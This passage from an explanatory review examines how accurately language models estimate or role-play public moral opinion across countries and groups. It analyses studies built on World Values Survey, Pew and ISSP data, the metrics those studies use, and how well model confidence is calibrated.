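| Qwen3 14B | 0.236 | 0.213 | 0.263 | 0.458 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.278 | 0.285 | 0.248 | 0.372 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.223 | 0.185 | 0.274 | 0.427 |

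The base models were better emulators in all 21 comparisons. The post-trained models were generally better estimators, except in the smallest pair, where neither version beat equal shares. Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers tested only on estimation, had the lowest error, 0.142, a little over half the equal-shares error.

The base models emulated public opinion well only in relative terms. By total variation distance, they beat a baseline that gives each answer an equal share in just 11 of 21 cases. By Wasserstein distance, they beat it in 20, which means that when they put people in the wrong category, it was usually a neighboring one.

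Claude's average also doesn't show how its accuracy differed between political groups. Its distance was 0.119 for very liberal Americans and 0.174 for very conservative ones. Guessing equal shares would have scored 0.343 and 0.235, respectively. Claude's distance was therefore about 65% smaller than the equal-shares guess for very liberal Americans, but only 26% smaller for very conservative ones.

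Post-trained models also exaggerated how much groups disagree when role-playing their members. Grief-Albert and colleagues measured the distance between the answers of every pair of groups, both in the survey and in the emulated data. The post-trained models made the groups roughly twice as different as they really are, while the base models shrank the differences to about 70% of their true size. Meister and colleagues had seen something similar with books. When asked how likely they were to read a book, models playing Democrats answered "very likely" 25% of the time, compared with 12% for actual Democrats.

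Why post-training hurts emulation is still unclear. Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that it gives the model a single assistant character, which then has to play every respondent. A simpler possibility is that post-training makes the model's output less varied. Measured by shared two-word phrases, the post-trained models' answers were 8 to 14 times as similar to one another as the base models' answers were, even though the researchers had set a high temperature to encourage variety.

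Some of the error in the emulation figures comes from how they were measured. The model that sorted the free-text answers agreed with a human annotator only 74% of the time, and between 13% and 21% of the base models' answers were unusable. With about 80 usable answers per question, even a perfect emulator would typically be off by around 0.07 by chance. The survey is also older than much of the models' training text, so a model could score worse for reflecting more recent opinion.

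But the biggest limitation for anyone interested in moral opinion is that the questions were about economic inequality, so Claude's 0.142 doesn't measure how accurately it reports moral views. American opinion on inequality follows party lines closely, so a model can predict much of what a group thinks about it from the group's politics. There is some evidence that direct questions work best on moral topics too, since *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (Dillion, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that repeated sampling was generally the weakest method there. Measuring the size of the errors on moral topics still requires moral surveys.

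### Perfect correlation, wrong majorities

Studies of moral opinion often compare a single number per question, such as the share who say "wrong" or a country's average rating. Let *sᵢ* be the survey's figure for item *i*, *mᵢ* the model's, and *n* the number of items. The mean absolute error is the average size of the miss:

MAE = (1/*n*) Σ |*mᵢ* − *sᵢ*|

The correlation, usually Pearson's *r*, measures how closely the two sets of figures rise and fall together. With *m̄* and *s̄* as the two averages, it is

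*r* = Σ (*mᵢ* − *m̄*)(*sᵢ* − *s̄*) ÷ √[Σ (*mᵢ* − *m̄*)² × Σ (*sᵢ* − *s̄*)²]

The correlation coefficient *r* runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising straight line. Adding the same amount to all of the model's figures leaves *r* unchanged, because the formula uses only differences from the average. Doubling them all doesn't change it either.

The next table uses Pew's 2025 figures for the share of Americans who call each behavior morally wrong, with estimates from two invented models.

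| Behavior | Survey (%) | Model A (%) | Model B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drinking alcohol | 16 | 36 | 25 |
| Gambling | 29 | 49 | 20 |
| The death penalty | 34 | 54 | 40 |
| Homosexuality | 39 | 59 | 35 |
| Abortion | 47 | 67 | 45 |
| Correlation with the survey | | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Mean absolute error (points) | | 20 | 6 |
| Majorities wrongly reported | | 3 | 0 |

Model A's estimates are exactly 20 points too high on every item, so their correlation with Pew's figures is perfect. But they imply that most Americans think the death penalty, homosexuality and abortion are wrong, which is false in all three cases by Pew's count. Model B has a lower correlation because it puts gambling below alcohol when it should be well above, but it never shows a minority view as a majority one. A researcher who reported only correlations would wrongly recommend Model A.

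Dillion and colleagues' results include a milder case with real models. Across 36 questions about family values in 32 countries, GPT-4.1's estimates of the average answer correlated more strongly with the survey results than Llama 3.3 70B's (0.60 against 0.50), but had a larger average squared error (0.43 against 0.34).

Correlation is still useful for testing whether a model's answers reflect that Indonesians condemn gambling more than Canadians do. Sometimes it is also the only sensible score. Mohammadi and colleagues compare the probabilities a model assigns to opposite phrases. The differences have no natural scale, so the researchers rescale each model's results to make its lowest score −1 and its highest 1. The rescaled scores can still show which countries and topics a model treats as stricter, but they can't show whether it would correctly identify the majority view on any question.

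## What do tests built on World Values Survey and Pew questions show?

Most tests of whether language models know what people in different countries believe is moral use two surveys, the World Values Survey of 2017 to 2022 and a Pew survey from 2013. Between 2023 and 2025, the best reported correlation with the World Values Survey rose from 0.41 to 0.90. Newer models explain part of the rise, but researchers also changed how they questioned the models. GPT-4o scored 0.50 in one study and 0.89 in another by some of the same researchers.

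### The first test, on GPT-2 and GPT-3

In *Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models*, Ramezani and Xu (2023) asked whether models trained almost entirely on English text had learned how moral views differ between countries. For each country and act, they averaged the survey answers on a scale from −1 (never justifiable, or morally unacceptable) to 1 (always justifiable, or morally acceptable). They used World Values Survey data on 19 acts in 55 countries and Pew data on eight acts in 39 countries.

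They scored the models with the opposite-phrase method that *EvalMORAAL* later adopted, using endings to sentences such as "In Kenya, getting a divorce is":

score = (1/5) Σ log(*P*⁺ₖ ÷ *P*⁻ₖ), for *k* from 1 to 5

*P*⁺ is the probability of an approving ending such as "always justifiable", *P*⁻ is the probability of its opposite, and *k* indexes five pairs of phrases. A positive score means the approving endings are more likely on average.

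GPT-3, the largest model tested, had a correlation of 0.41 with the World Values Survey and 0.50 with Pew. The correlation was 0.85 when no country was named and the test used a list of 100 actions that English speakers had rated online. That list was easier because it included actions like killing people, which almost everyone condemns. But the difference is large enough to suggest that GPT-3 had learned more about what English speakers condemn than about how countries differ.

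Even the 0.41 correlation depends little on knowledge of particular countries. When the researchers left out the country names, GPT-3's scores still correlated at 0.35 with the World Values Survey ratings. The survey covers acts ranging from divorce to theft and wife-beating, so a model can get a decent correlation just by ranking the acts correctly.

In figures from *LLMs as mirrors of societal moral standards* (Meijer, Mohammadi and Bagheri, 2024), the variance between countries is 0.075 for a typical act. The variance between the acts' worldwide averages is at least 0.024, judging by the five averages the paper lists and the overall mean. A model that gave every country the correct worldwide average for each act would therefore reach a correlation of at least √(0.024 ÷ (0.024 + 0.075)), or about 0.5. That is better than GPT-3 did with the country names included. Country names helped more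 on the Pew questions, raising GPT-3's correlation from 0.34 to 0.50, because countries disagree more about each of those acts and a model therefore gains more by distinguishing between countries.

### Association or report?

The probability a model assigns to a phrase measures how strongly the model associates a country and an act with approval, which is not the same as reporting opinion. The sentence "In Kenya, getting a divorce is wrong" literally makes a claim about divorce, not about what Kenyans believe. The text that makes this sentence likely could come from Kenyans or from foreigners writing about Kenya, and Ramezani and Xu acknowledge that they can't tell which.

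They also tried the wording "People in Kenya believe getting a divorce is wrong", which is phrased as a report. GPT-3's correlation with the World Values Survey fell from 0.41 to 0.08, and all three GPT-2 models had negative correlations. But GPT-3's correlation with Pew rose slightly, from 0.50 to 0.54. If the scores measured a stable belief about Kenyan opinion, making the question more explicit should not have affected the two correlations so differently.

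In the part of the study closest to a test of reports, the researchers used a multiple-choice question to ask GPT-3 whether people in a country believe an act is acceptable, unacceptable or something in between. The average of five answers had a correlation of 0.35 with the World Values Survey and 0.66 with Pew. Pew's website was evidently in GPT-3's training data, because the model could reproduce sentences from it. But the model had not simply memorized the results, since its ratings and its ranking of countries differed from Pew's.

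### What training on survey answers changed

Ramezani and Xu then trained GPT-2 on the survey answers, written as sentences such as "A person in Kenya believes getting a divorce is not justifiable." They used 80% of the country and act combinations for training and tested the model on the rest. The correlation between its scores and the World Values Survey rose from 0.27 to 0.83. The correlation was 0.76 when they withheld whole countries from training and 0.51 when they withheld whole acts. When they withheld countries, the training data still included other countries' ratings of every act, so some of the 0.76 may again come from ranking acts rather than telling countries apart.

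The training also made GPT-2 worse at matching English speakers' ratings of the 100 actions. The correlation between its scores and their ratings fell from 0.80 to about 0.71 after training on the World Values Survey, and to between 0.61 and 0.67 after training on Pew. The 100 actions came without a country name, so GPT-2's scores for them are closer to its own answers than to a report of what people believe. Training it on the beliefs of people in many countries therefore also changed its own answers about right and wrong.

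### Small models and the problem of units

Papadopoulou, Mohammadi and Bagheri (2024), at Utrecht University, applied the same method to seven other models, all small and open, in *Large Language Models as Mirrors of Societal Moral Standards*. They reported each pair of phrases separately, and the results depended heavily on the phrases. For BLOOMZ-560M, the model that did best overall, the correlation with the World Values Survey was −0.36 when sentences ended in "morally good" or "morally bad" and 0.26 when they ended in "ethically right" or "ethically wrong". Because near-synonyms can reverse the sign of the correlation, it is hard to tell how well such a model represents a country's moral views.

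The method is also hard to replicate. Ramezani and Xu found a correlation of 0.47 between GPT-2 Large's scores and the Pew survey. Papadopoulou and colleagues used the same model, survey and sentence template and found −0.23. The teams treated unanswered questions differently and may also have extracted the model's probabilities differently.

Meijer and colleagues examined whether models understate how much countries disagree. They compared the average score and the variance between countries in the surveys with the same measures for five small models. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) reports the same figures. Each variance in the table is the variance between countries for a single act, averaged over all acts.

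| Source | World Values Survey: average | World Values Survey: variance | Pew 2013: average | Pew 2013: variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | −0.58 | 0.075 | −0.24 | 0.138 |
| BLOOMZ-560M | 0.47 | 0.004 | 0.25 | 0.006 |
| OPT-125M | 0.10 | 0.012 | 0.25 | 0.027 |
| Qwen2 0.5B | 0.24 | 0.021 | 0.22 | 0.019 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.32 | 0.015 | 0.16 | 0.032 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.41 | 0.013 | 0.23 | 0.024 |

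Every model rated the acts as more acceptable than the surveyed public did and showed less than a third of the real variance between countries. Homosexuality is an extreme case, with an average of −0.40 in the World Values Survey and wide differences between countries. BLOOMZ gave it 0.87, with almost no differences between countries. The researchers conclude that the models reflect the fairly liberal views of Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies.

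That conclusion is stronger than the data allow, because a difference between log-probabilities has no natural zero or unit. "Right" may be a more likely next word than "wrong" because it also begins phrases like "right around the corner", so a positive score needn't mean the model represents an act as accepted. Multiplying all of a model's scores by three would make their variance nine times as large without changing how countries compare with one another. The table therefore can't show how permissive or uniform the models' picture of the world is.

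Some other results don't depend on units, and they are just as bad. No model's variances correlated significantly with the surveys' variances, so the models' answers didn't show which acts countries disagree about most. In the World Values Survey, those are sex before marriage and homosexuality, but Qwen2 and BLOOMZ each put one of the two among the three acts that countries agree about most. When asked whether pairs of countries hold similar or different views on an act, all five models were right about half the time, which is no better than guessing. Two of them each gave the same answer almost every time.

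These results show that some very small models contained little information about moral opinion, but they aren't evidence that language models in general exaggerate acceptance. The largest model tested had 774 million parameters (the internal numbers adjusted in training), compared with GPT-3's 175 billion.

Larger models did not always match the World Values Survey more closely. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (Mohammadi, Papadopoulou et al., 2025) reported correlations with the survey of 0.54 for GPT-3.5, 0.50 for GPT-4o and 0.44 for Google's Gemma 9B. Llama 2 70B, which is much larger than Gemma, scored −0.33, and a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model scored −0.08. The researchers couldn't get phrase probabilities from GPT-4o, so they asked it to rate each act from −1 to 1. GPT-4o could therefore have outscored the open models because its question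 was easier rather than because it knew more.

### Twenty models, two methods

In *EvalMORAAL* (October 2025), Mohammadi and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by using both methods on all 20 of their models. They measured phrase probabilities, and they also asked each model to recall a country's main social norms about an act, reason about whether the act is morally acceptable in that culture, and give a score from −1 to 1. They asked five times for each country and act and averaged the scores. The table shows the correlations for five of the models.

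| Model | World Values Survey: phrase probabilities | World Values Survey: direct rating | Pew 2013: phrase probabilities | Pew 2013: direct rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| o1-mini | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.84 |

Direct ratings did better for every model on both surveys, by an average of 0.10 for the World Values Survey and 0.17 for Pew. This fits the wider finding that models describe opinion better when asked for the description outright. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, though, because when a company didn't release its model's probabilities, the researchers made very coarse estimates by having the model produce one token 20 times and counting how often the target came up.

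The correlations are also much higher than in the group's earlier work, for reasons that are only partly clear. The reasoning steps and the averaging could explain GPT-4o's rise from 0.50 to 0.89. But Llama 3.3 70B rose from 0.04 to 0.66 on phrase probabilities, even though the method was nearly the same and only some of the phrases had changed. Since scores can change this much between similar tests, the rise from GPT-3's 0.41 to Claude 3 Opus's 0.90 doesn't show how much models improved between 2020 and 2024.

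A correlation of 0.90 is still a good result, well above the 0.5 that the act averages alone guarantee. Running the same prompts without country names, as Ramezani and Xu did, would show how much of the correlation comes from knowledge of countries. The wording also matters. If a model is asked whether divorce is "morally acceptable in that culture" about a country where the clergy condemn it but most people don't, it might describe the official or religious norm instead of what most people think.

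Despite their high correlations, even the three best models missed the surveys' average for political violence by a mean of 0.41, or 1.8 points on the original 1-to-10 scale. Their errors were smallest for drinking alcohol, at 0.17.

However, the figures for violence in *EvalMORAAL* are hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. The 20 models gave terrorism an average score of −0.91, and their average error on it works out to about 0.50. Both figures can be correct only if the surveyed public rated terrorism at −0.59 or higher. That would make terrorism about as acceptable as the average act on the list, which includes divorce and sex before marriage. More likely, the two figures come from different scoring methods, or one of them is a mistake.

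### The gap between Western and other regions

Averaged over the 20 models, the correlation with survey answers was 0.82 in Western regions and 0.61 elsewhere. The models did worst in sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia and the Middle East. Ramezani and Xu had found a gap in the same direction with much older models.

Part of this gap could be a statistical artifact, because a correlation within a region depends on how much opinion varies there as well as on how large the errors are. In Pew's 2025 survey, between 83% and 93% of Indonesians disapproved of each of six of the nine behaviors, while American disapproval ranged from 8% to 90%. Ten-point errors in a model's estimates could easily put those six behaviors in the wrong order for Indonesia but would hardly affect the correlation for the United States. The correlation could therefore be lower in strict societies even if the errors were the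 same size.

But a narrow range of opinion probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because it wouldn't produce errors in a consistent direction, which Ramezani and Xu also found. Relative to its other scores, GPT-3 overestimated how acceptable people in poorer and non-Western countries found abortion, political violence and wife-beating. It underestimated how acceptable people in rich Western countries found homosexuality, divorce and sex before marriage.

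### What a score of zero means

Like *EvalMORAAL*, the other studies score Pew's "not a moral issue" as 0, halfway between acceptable (1) and unacceptable (−1). A country where everyone calls an act "not a moral issue" therefore gets the same score as a country split evenly between "acceptable" and "unacceptable".

This happens in Pew's 2025 figures for the United States. Gambling scores −0.09 and the death penalty 0.04, which are almost the same, even though half of Americans say gambling is not a moral issue and 72% take a side on the death penalty. A model could describe Americans as sharply divided over gambling and still get a perfect score.

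The studies treat people who didn't answer in three incompatible ways:

- In *EvalMORAAL*, they count as 0, the midpoint, on both surveys.
- In the group's earlier papers, they also count as 0 on the World Values Survey, but before the researchers convert the scale, which runs from 1 to 10. A 0 is therefore harsher than "never justifiable". If 90% of a country answered 1 and the rest refused, its average would be 0.9, which no set of real answers could produce.
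- Papadopoulou and colleagues scored refusals on the Pew survey as −1, the same as "morally unacceptable". They did the same with people who said it depends on the situation.

Counting missing answers as zeros changes the averages, though Meijer and colleagues justify the zeros as a way to prevent this. Leaving those people out of the calculation would have kept their missing answers from influencing the averages. *EvalMORAAL* does acknowledge that its zeros pull averages toward the middle and treat missing answers as neutral ones.

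Some scores may not be based on any survey answers. Ramezani and Xu had World Values Survey data for 1,028 combinations of country and act. *EvalMORAAL* uses 1,045, which is every combination of 55 countries and 19 acts. The extra 17 are presumably questions that interviewers never asked in a particular country, with zeros in place of the answers. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, found that missing items in the survey cluster on politically and morally sensitive questions in authoritarian, religious and post-conflict societies. These zeros would therefore fall mostly in countries where models already seem to do worst.

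*EvalMORAAL* also records a 0 when its software can't find a score in a model's reply. Replies were limited to 150 tokens for all three steps, so some may have been cut off before the score. Without a count of these failures, nobody can tell how many of the "neutral" ratings are actually missing scores.

### Did Pew interview only 100 people per country?

Ramezani and Xu write that Pew surveyed 100 people in each country in 2013 and asked the questions in English. Four later papers from the Utrecht group repeat the figure of 100, one of them as an approximation, and three of the four repeat the claim about English.

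The figure is wrong, since Pew Research Center's *Spring 2013 Survey* (2013) lists 37,653 respondents in 39 countries, or about 965 per country. With 100 people per country, the margin of error would be about 10 points instead of 3, which is often too wide to show whether a majority held a view. The mistake may come from Ramezani and Xu's training data, for which they drew 100 answers per country and act to keep the countries balanced. The error probably didn't affect the correlations, which use each country's average answer.

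The claim about English can't be right for most of the countries either. Pew Research Center's *About the 2013 Spring Pew Global Attitudes Survey* describes national samples, interviewed by telephone or face to face. Most of the samples represented at least 95% of a country's adults, according to *Poll*, a Washington Examiner news report on the same survey. Pollsters could not have covered that much of the population in Turkey or Brazil by interviewing people in English.

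Some of the survey samples have weaknesses that the model studies don't mention. The samples in China and Pakistan were disproportionately urban, and those in Indonesia and four other countries left out some rural or hard-to-reach people. If rural Chinese people are stricter than urban ones, a model that correctly described Chinese adults as a whole would get a lower score than it deserved.

The survey's age is a bigger problem. A model that gives the current figure for Kenyan disapproval of divorce scores worse than one that gives the much higher figure from 2013. The researchers want an answer for 2013, but their prompts don't mention a year. Pew's 2025 survey would be a fairer standard for current opinion, although it covers only 25 countries.

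### Tests on 2026 models

All 20 models in *EvalMORAAL* date from 2024 or earlier, so its correlations are weak evidence about the assistants people use now. More recent work has tested newer models and mostly stopped relying on phrase probabilities. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) tests whether naming a country moves a model's answers toward that country's survey results. Its models include GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it uses 101 World Values Survey questions in seven languages, while *EvalMORAAL* used only English.

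Daryani and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen3.6-Plus to estimate what share of people in each of 40 countries gave each answer to World Values Survey questions, including questions on homosexuality and abortion. They asked every question ten times per country and averaged each model's estimates. They then used these averages to calculate two scores for each country, one for how traditional or secular its values are and one for how far its people put self-expression and tolerance ahead of economic and physical security.

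The models generally placed countries close to their most recent survey positions, though their answers tended to lag several years behind. When given a specific year, the models reproduced only part of the actual change, and they showed change in countries where there had been little. They rarely reproduced reversals, in which a country moved in one direction and then back.

This is better evidence about current models than any of the phrase-probability studies, but it doesn't measure how accurately the models report moral opinion. The two scores combine questions about homosexuality and abortion with questions about national pride, political priorities and what children should learn at home. A model could overestimate acceptance of abortion in a country, underestimate acceptance of homosexuality, and still place the country correctly.

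## How accurate are estimates for a single country, and does confidence track the error?

Dillion and colleagues checked accuracy on individual moral questions rather than on combined scores, first for Americans and then for people in 32 countries. They also asked the models to report their confidence. None of the models they tested is newer than August 2025.

### Agreement with Americans

In the first study, 727 Americans rated 144 scenarios from −4 (extremely immoral) to 4 (extremely moral). Half of the scenarios came from earlier psychology studies, and the researchers wrote the other half by changing morally relevant details, such as how much harm an act caused. Four models rated the same scenarios, and the correlation between their ratings and the Americans' average ratings ranged from 0.93 (GPT-3.5) to 0.97 (GPT-5).

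These high correlations don't show that the models can report what Americans think. Each model was asked to rate how ethical the scenario was, with no mention of anyone else's opinion, so the ratings are the models' own answers.

The correlations also make the agreement look closer than it is, because the scenarios include both helpful and harmful acts, which makes them easy to rank. GPT-5's typical error (the square root of its average squared error) was 1 point, and Qwen3 32B's was about 0.75. The average ratings from two random halves of the human raters differed by only 0.23 points.

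Memorized ratings probably don't explain the agreement. Correlations were slightly lower for the new scenarios (0.89 to 0.95) than for the published ones (0.97 to 0.98), but the models' errors were not significantly larger.

In 2025, Schröder and colleagues reworded 30 of the published scenarios and found that models matched people much less well on the new versions. Some of those versions made little sense, such as "Person X rescued a tree from an injured kitten". Dillion and colleagues later found that people considered the reworded versions more confusing and disagreed about them more. The models' error was 1.08 points higher on the reworded versions than on the originals. Controlling for confusion and disagreement reduced this gap to 0.44 points, which was no longer statistically significant, though with only 30 pairs of scenarios a gap of that size could still be real.

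### Estimating averages in 32 countries

The second study comes much closer to testing reports of moral opinion. It uses the 36 family-values questions mentioned earlier, from the International Social Survey Programme's 2022 survey. In a typical prompt, the model received a description of a sample of 882 Australians, a question and its answer scale, and had to estimate the sample's average answer. The estimates correlated with the real averages at 0.60 for GPT-4.1 and 0.50 for Llama 3.3 70B.

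This task is harder because the model has to describe other people's views, so a tendency to answer as most Americans would no longer helps much. Its estimates also have to reflect how opinion differs between countries such as Denmark and the Philippines. Neither model could have memorized the results, which came out in August 2025, after both models' training had ended. But their training data may have included results from the survey's four earlier rounds on the topic.

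But the drop in correlation from 0.97 to 0.60 exaggerates the difference in accuracy. GPT-4.1's typical error was 0.66 points and Llama's was 0.58. The questions had about five answer options on average, so these errors are roughly 15% of the scale's range, compared with 9% to 17% in the first study. The correlations differ more than the errors, probably because average answers about family life are closer together than ratings of helpful and harmful acts.

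A very simple guess would have done about as well as GPT-4.1. The average squared error depends on the correlation *r* and on how widely the two sets of averages are spread:

MSE = bias² + *s*ₘ² + *s*ₕ² − 2*r* *s*ₘ *s*ₕ

Here *s*ₘ is the standard deviation of the model's estimates and *s*ₕ is that of the real averages. The paper also gives the slope of the line that best predicts the real averages from the estimates. This slope equals *r* *s*ₕ ÷ *s*ₘ. Solving for *s*ₕ², the variance of the real averages, gives 0.41 from GPT-4.1's results and 0.40 from Llama's. Guessing the overall average, 2.86, for every question in every country would therefore have given a squared error of about 0.41, compared with 0.43 for GPT-4.1 and 0.34 for Llama.

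GPT-4.1's estimates still contain useful information. Their main fault is exaggerating the differences between questions and countries by about 22%. Moving every estimate halfway toward the overall average would have cut the squared error to about 0.26. Llama understated the differences by about a fifth.

Both models did worst on Japan, with squared errors of 0.84 for GPT-4.1 and 0.64 for Llama. GPT-4.1 did best on the United States (0.25) and Llama on India (0.15). Newer models' accuracy also varies by country. Daryani and colleagues found an average placement error of 0.09 for Iran and 0.40 for Thailand, on a map where the average country is 0.40 from the center. Japan was again among the five countries that the models placed least accurately.

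### Five ways to recover the spread of answers

An average can hide a deeply divided country, so Dillion and colleagues also compared five ways of getting the full distribution of answers from a model:

- **Repeated sampling:** ask the same question 500 times and count the answers.
- **Stated shares:** ask what proportion of people would choose each answer.
- **Mean and spread:** ask for the average and the standard deviation, then build a bell curve from them, cut off at the ends of the scale.
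- **Detailed shape:** also ask how lopsided the distribution is, how heavy its tails are and whether it has two peaks.
- **Hybrid:** average the stated shares with the bell curve.

The table gives the average total variation distance from people's real answers, where lower is better. The first four models were tested on the American scenarios and the last two on the family questions, with all 32 countries pooled.

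| Method | GPT-5 | GPT-4o mini | GPT-3.5 | Qwen3 32B | GPT-4.1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Stated shares | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Mean and spread | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Detailed shape | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Hybrid | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.25 |

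Repeated sampling did worst for every model, except that Qwen's stated shares were even worse by Wasserstein distance (1.92, against 1.16 for its repeated answers). Stated shares worked very well for GPT-4.1 but badly for Qwen, which gave usable shares for only 81 of the 144 scenarios. Models that struggle to produce nine percentages adding up to 100 seem to do better when asked for only an average and a spread.

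The comparison in the American study is unfair to repeated sampling, because the repeated-sampling prompt asked 500 times for the model's own rating, while the stated-shares prompt asked how a sample of human participants would answer. The 32-country study fixed this by telling the model to answer as a randomly selected participant, but repeated sampling still did worst.

Some of the error in the American study comes from the survey itself. The 0.23-point gap between random halves of the raters implies that only about 90 people rated each scenario. With so few ratings spread over nine options, even someone who knew the true distribution would typically have an error of around 0.1, so GPT-5's 0.27 overstates how far its estimates are from that distribution.

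Averages computed from GPT-4.1's stated shares also appear to be more accurate than its direct estimates of the average. The error in an average can't be larger than the Wasserstein distance, which was 0.28 on the pooled questions. When GPT-4.1 estimated the pooled averages directly, its typical error was 0.50. The 0.50 figure gives extra weight to large misses, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

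### Why repeated sampling fails

As in the biased-coin experiment, a model can state the right percentages without answering at those rates. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) reports an extreme case. GPT-4o, told to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, answered A in all 200 attempts.

Raising the temperature makes unlikely answers more common. But on some of these tasks, the model put so much probability on one answer that a 70/30 split would have required a temperature of about 17, and OpenAI's maximum is 2.

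Having the model play different people doesn't solve the problem. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 100 Pew questions as 100 people with different demographic traits. The average total variation distance was 0.46, compared with 0.22 when the model directly stated the share of people choosing each answer. When they repeated 100 pairings of a person and a question 50 times each, the model gave the same answer every time in 57% of the pairings.

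On the 25 questions where GPT-4o's stated shares were least accurate, the role-played answers were even less accurate. The average distance was 0.34 for the stated shares and 0.49 for the role-played answers. Repeated sampling was therefore not the better choice here, even on questions where the model probably knew little about public opinion.

Morris, Leff and Enns report in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* that simulating more people doesn't remove the error either. When they increased the number of simulated Americans from 500 to 5,000, the average error fell only from 6.8 to 6.7 percentage points. They published the work with Verasight, which sells surveys of real people and so has a commercial interest in the result.

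### How often could a model name the wrong majority?

On the pooled family questions, GPT-4.1's stated shares put 13% of people in the wrong answer category. Its errors were larger for single countries, averaging 22% even with the best method for each country, chosen after seeing the results. The error was 20% for the United States, 15% for India and 32% for Taiwan. Llama's average was 29%.

Dillion and colleagues did not count how often the models named the wrong majority, but these distances limit when that can happen. If a model puts 20% of people in the wrong category, its figure for any combination of answers, such as "agree" plus "strongly agree", is off by at most 20 points. The model will then always name the right majority if more than 70% or fewer than 30% of people agree. Between those figures it could name the wrong one, but often won't, because many of the misplaced people move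 only from "agree" to "strongly agree", which doesn't change the combined figure.

Gong and colleagues compared GPT-4o mini's estimates for their 20 groups of Americans with the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, which surveyed about 60,000 adults. On average, the model's estimate of a group's mean answer was off by 14.7% of the response range. For a question with two options, that is 14.7 percentage points, enough to make a 60% majority look like a minority. After the researchers controlled for other traits and the question, errors were about 6.5 points larger for very conservative groups than for moderates. An estimate for the whole country could be more accurate, because errors for different groups partly cancel out.

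The study also reports an average Wasserstein distance of 0.090, scaled to a maximum of 1. This can't be on the same scale as the 14.7% error, because the error in a mean is never larger than the Wasserstein distance. The lower figure therefore doesn't show that the model is more accurate, and the 14.7% is easier to interpret.

There is no separate error figure for abortion. Gong and colleagues suggest that the model did better on abortion than on the average question, but their evidence is indirect. They converted the wording of each question into 100 numbers and looked for numbers that predicted the model's error. One of the numbers that predicted smaller errors also tended to be higher for questions about abortion, with a correlation of 0.43. With a correlation of that size, the model could still do badly on abortion. Another limitation is that the questions were about policy, and someone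 can think abortion is wrong without wanting to ban it.

How often pollsters have asked a question may affect accuracy more than its topic does. Morris and colleagues report that simulated Americans came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump, but missed by up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. None of these were moral questions. If the pattern holds for moral questions, accuracy on gambling or divorce, which Gallup asks about every year, would be weak evidence of accuracy on one that pollsters have rarely asked.

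Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, had GPT-5.4 play each of the 2,012 Singaporeans in the World Values Survey 30 times. On a scale from 1 (divorce is never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable), the real respondents averaged 4.14. The simulated respondents averaged 6.02 when the model answered the questionnaire in parts and 6.24 when it answered everything at once. Both simulated averages are on the approving side of the scale's midpoint, unlike the real one.

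On benefits fraud, practically all the simulated Singaporeans answered 1. The real average was 2.51, so at least 17% of the real respondents chose a number above 1. Both versions of the simulation also gave an average of 1.00 for theft, bribery and four kinds of violence. Lam and colleagues tested only role-play, so GPT-5.4 might well be more accurate if asked directly what share of Singaporeans accept divorce.

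### Does the model know when it is wrong?

If models were less confident when their estimates were poor, users would know which estimates to distrust. Dillion and colleagues asked five of their models for a confidence score from 1 to 7. The table shows how these scores correlated with disagreement among people (the standard deviation of their answers) and with the model's error in estimating people's average answer. A useful confidence score would have a clearly negative correlation with error.

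| Model | Tested on | Correlation with human disagreement | Correlation with model's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 144 US scenarios | −0.44 | −0.02 |
| GPT-4o mini | 144 US scenarios | −0.32 | 0.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 144 US scenarios | −0.22 | −0.21 |
| GPT-4.1 | 36 questions, by country | −0.15 | −0.04 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 36 questions, by country | −0.41 | −0.22 |
| GPT-4.1 | 36 questions, pooled | 0.03 | 0.35 |
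| Llama 3.3 70B | 36 questions, pooled | −0.48 | −0.39 |

Most models were less confident when people disagreed more, but only Llama and GPT-3.5 were less confident when their own errors were larger. On the pooled questions, GPT-4.1 was more confident where it was further off. That result is based on only 36 questions, so the true correlation between its confidence and its error could be anywhere from almost zero to about 0.6.

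The American results provide little evidence on whether models' confidence tracks the error in their reports, because the models reported confidence in their own moral ratings, not in an estimate of what Americans think. A model can reasonably be sure that an act is wrong even if most people accept it, so GPT-5's correlation of −0.02 isn't necessarily a failure. The 32-country study is the better test because its models reported confidence in the estimate itself.

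Confidence did track error in some cases, though the results were generally poor. GPT-4.1's average confidence was higher for countries where its estimates were more accurate (a correlation of −0.42 with error), though its confidence was almost useless for judging its estimate for a single question in a single country. When GPT-5 estimated the shares of Americans who would choose each rating, its confidence was higher where the total variation distance was smaller (−0.39). Agreement among people might explain both correlations, if it makes the model more confident and the shares easier to estimate. GPT-3.5's distances were instead larger where it was more confident (0.28).

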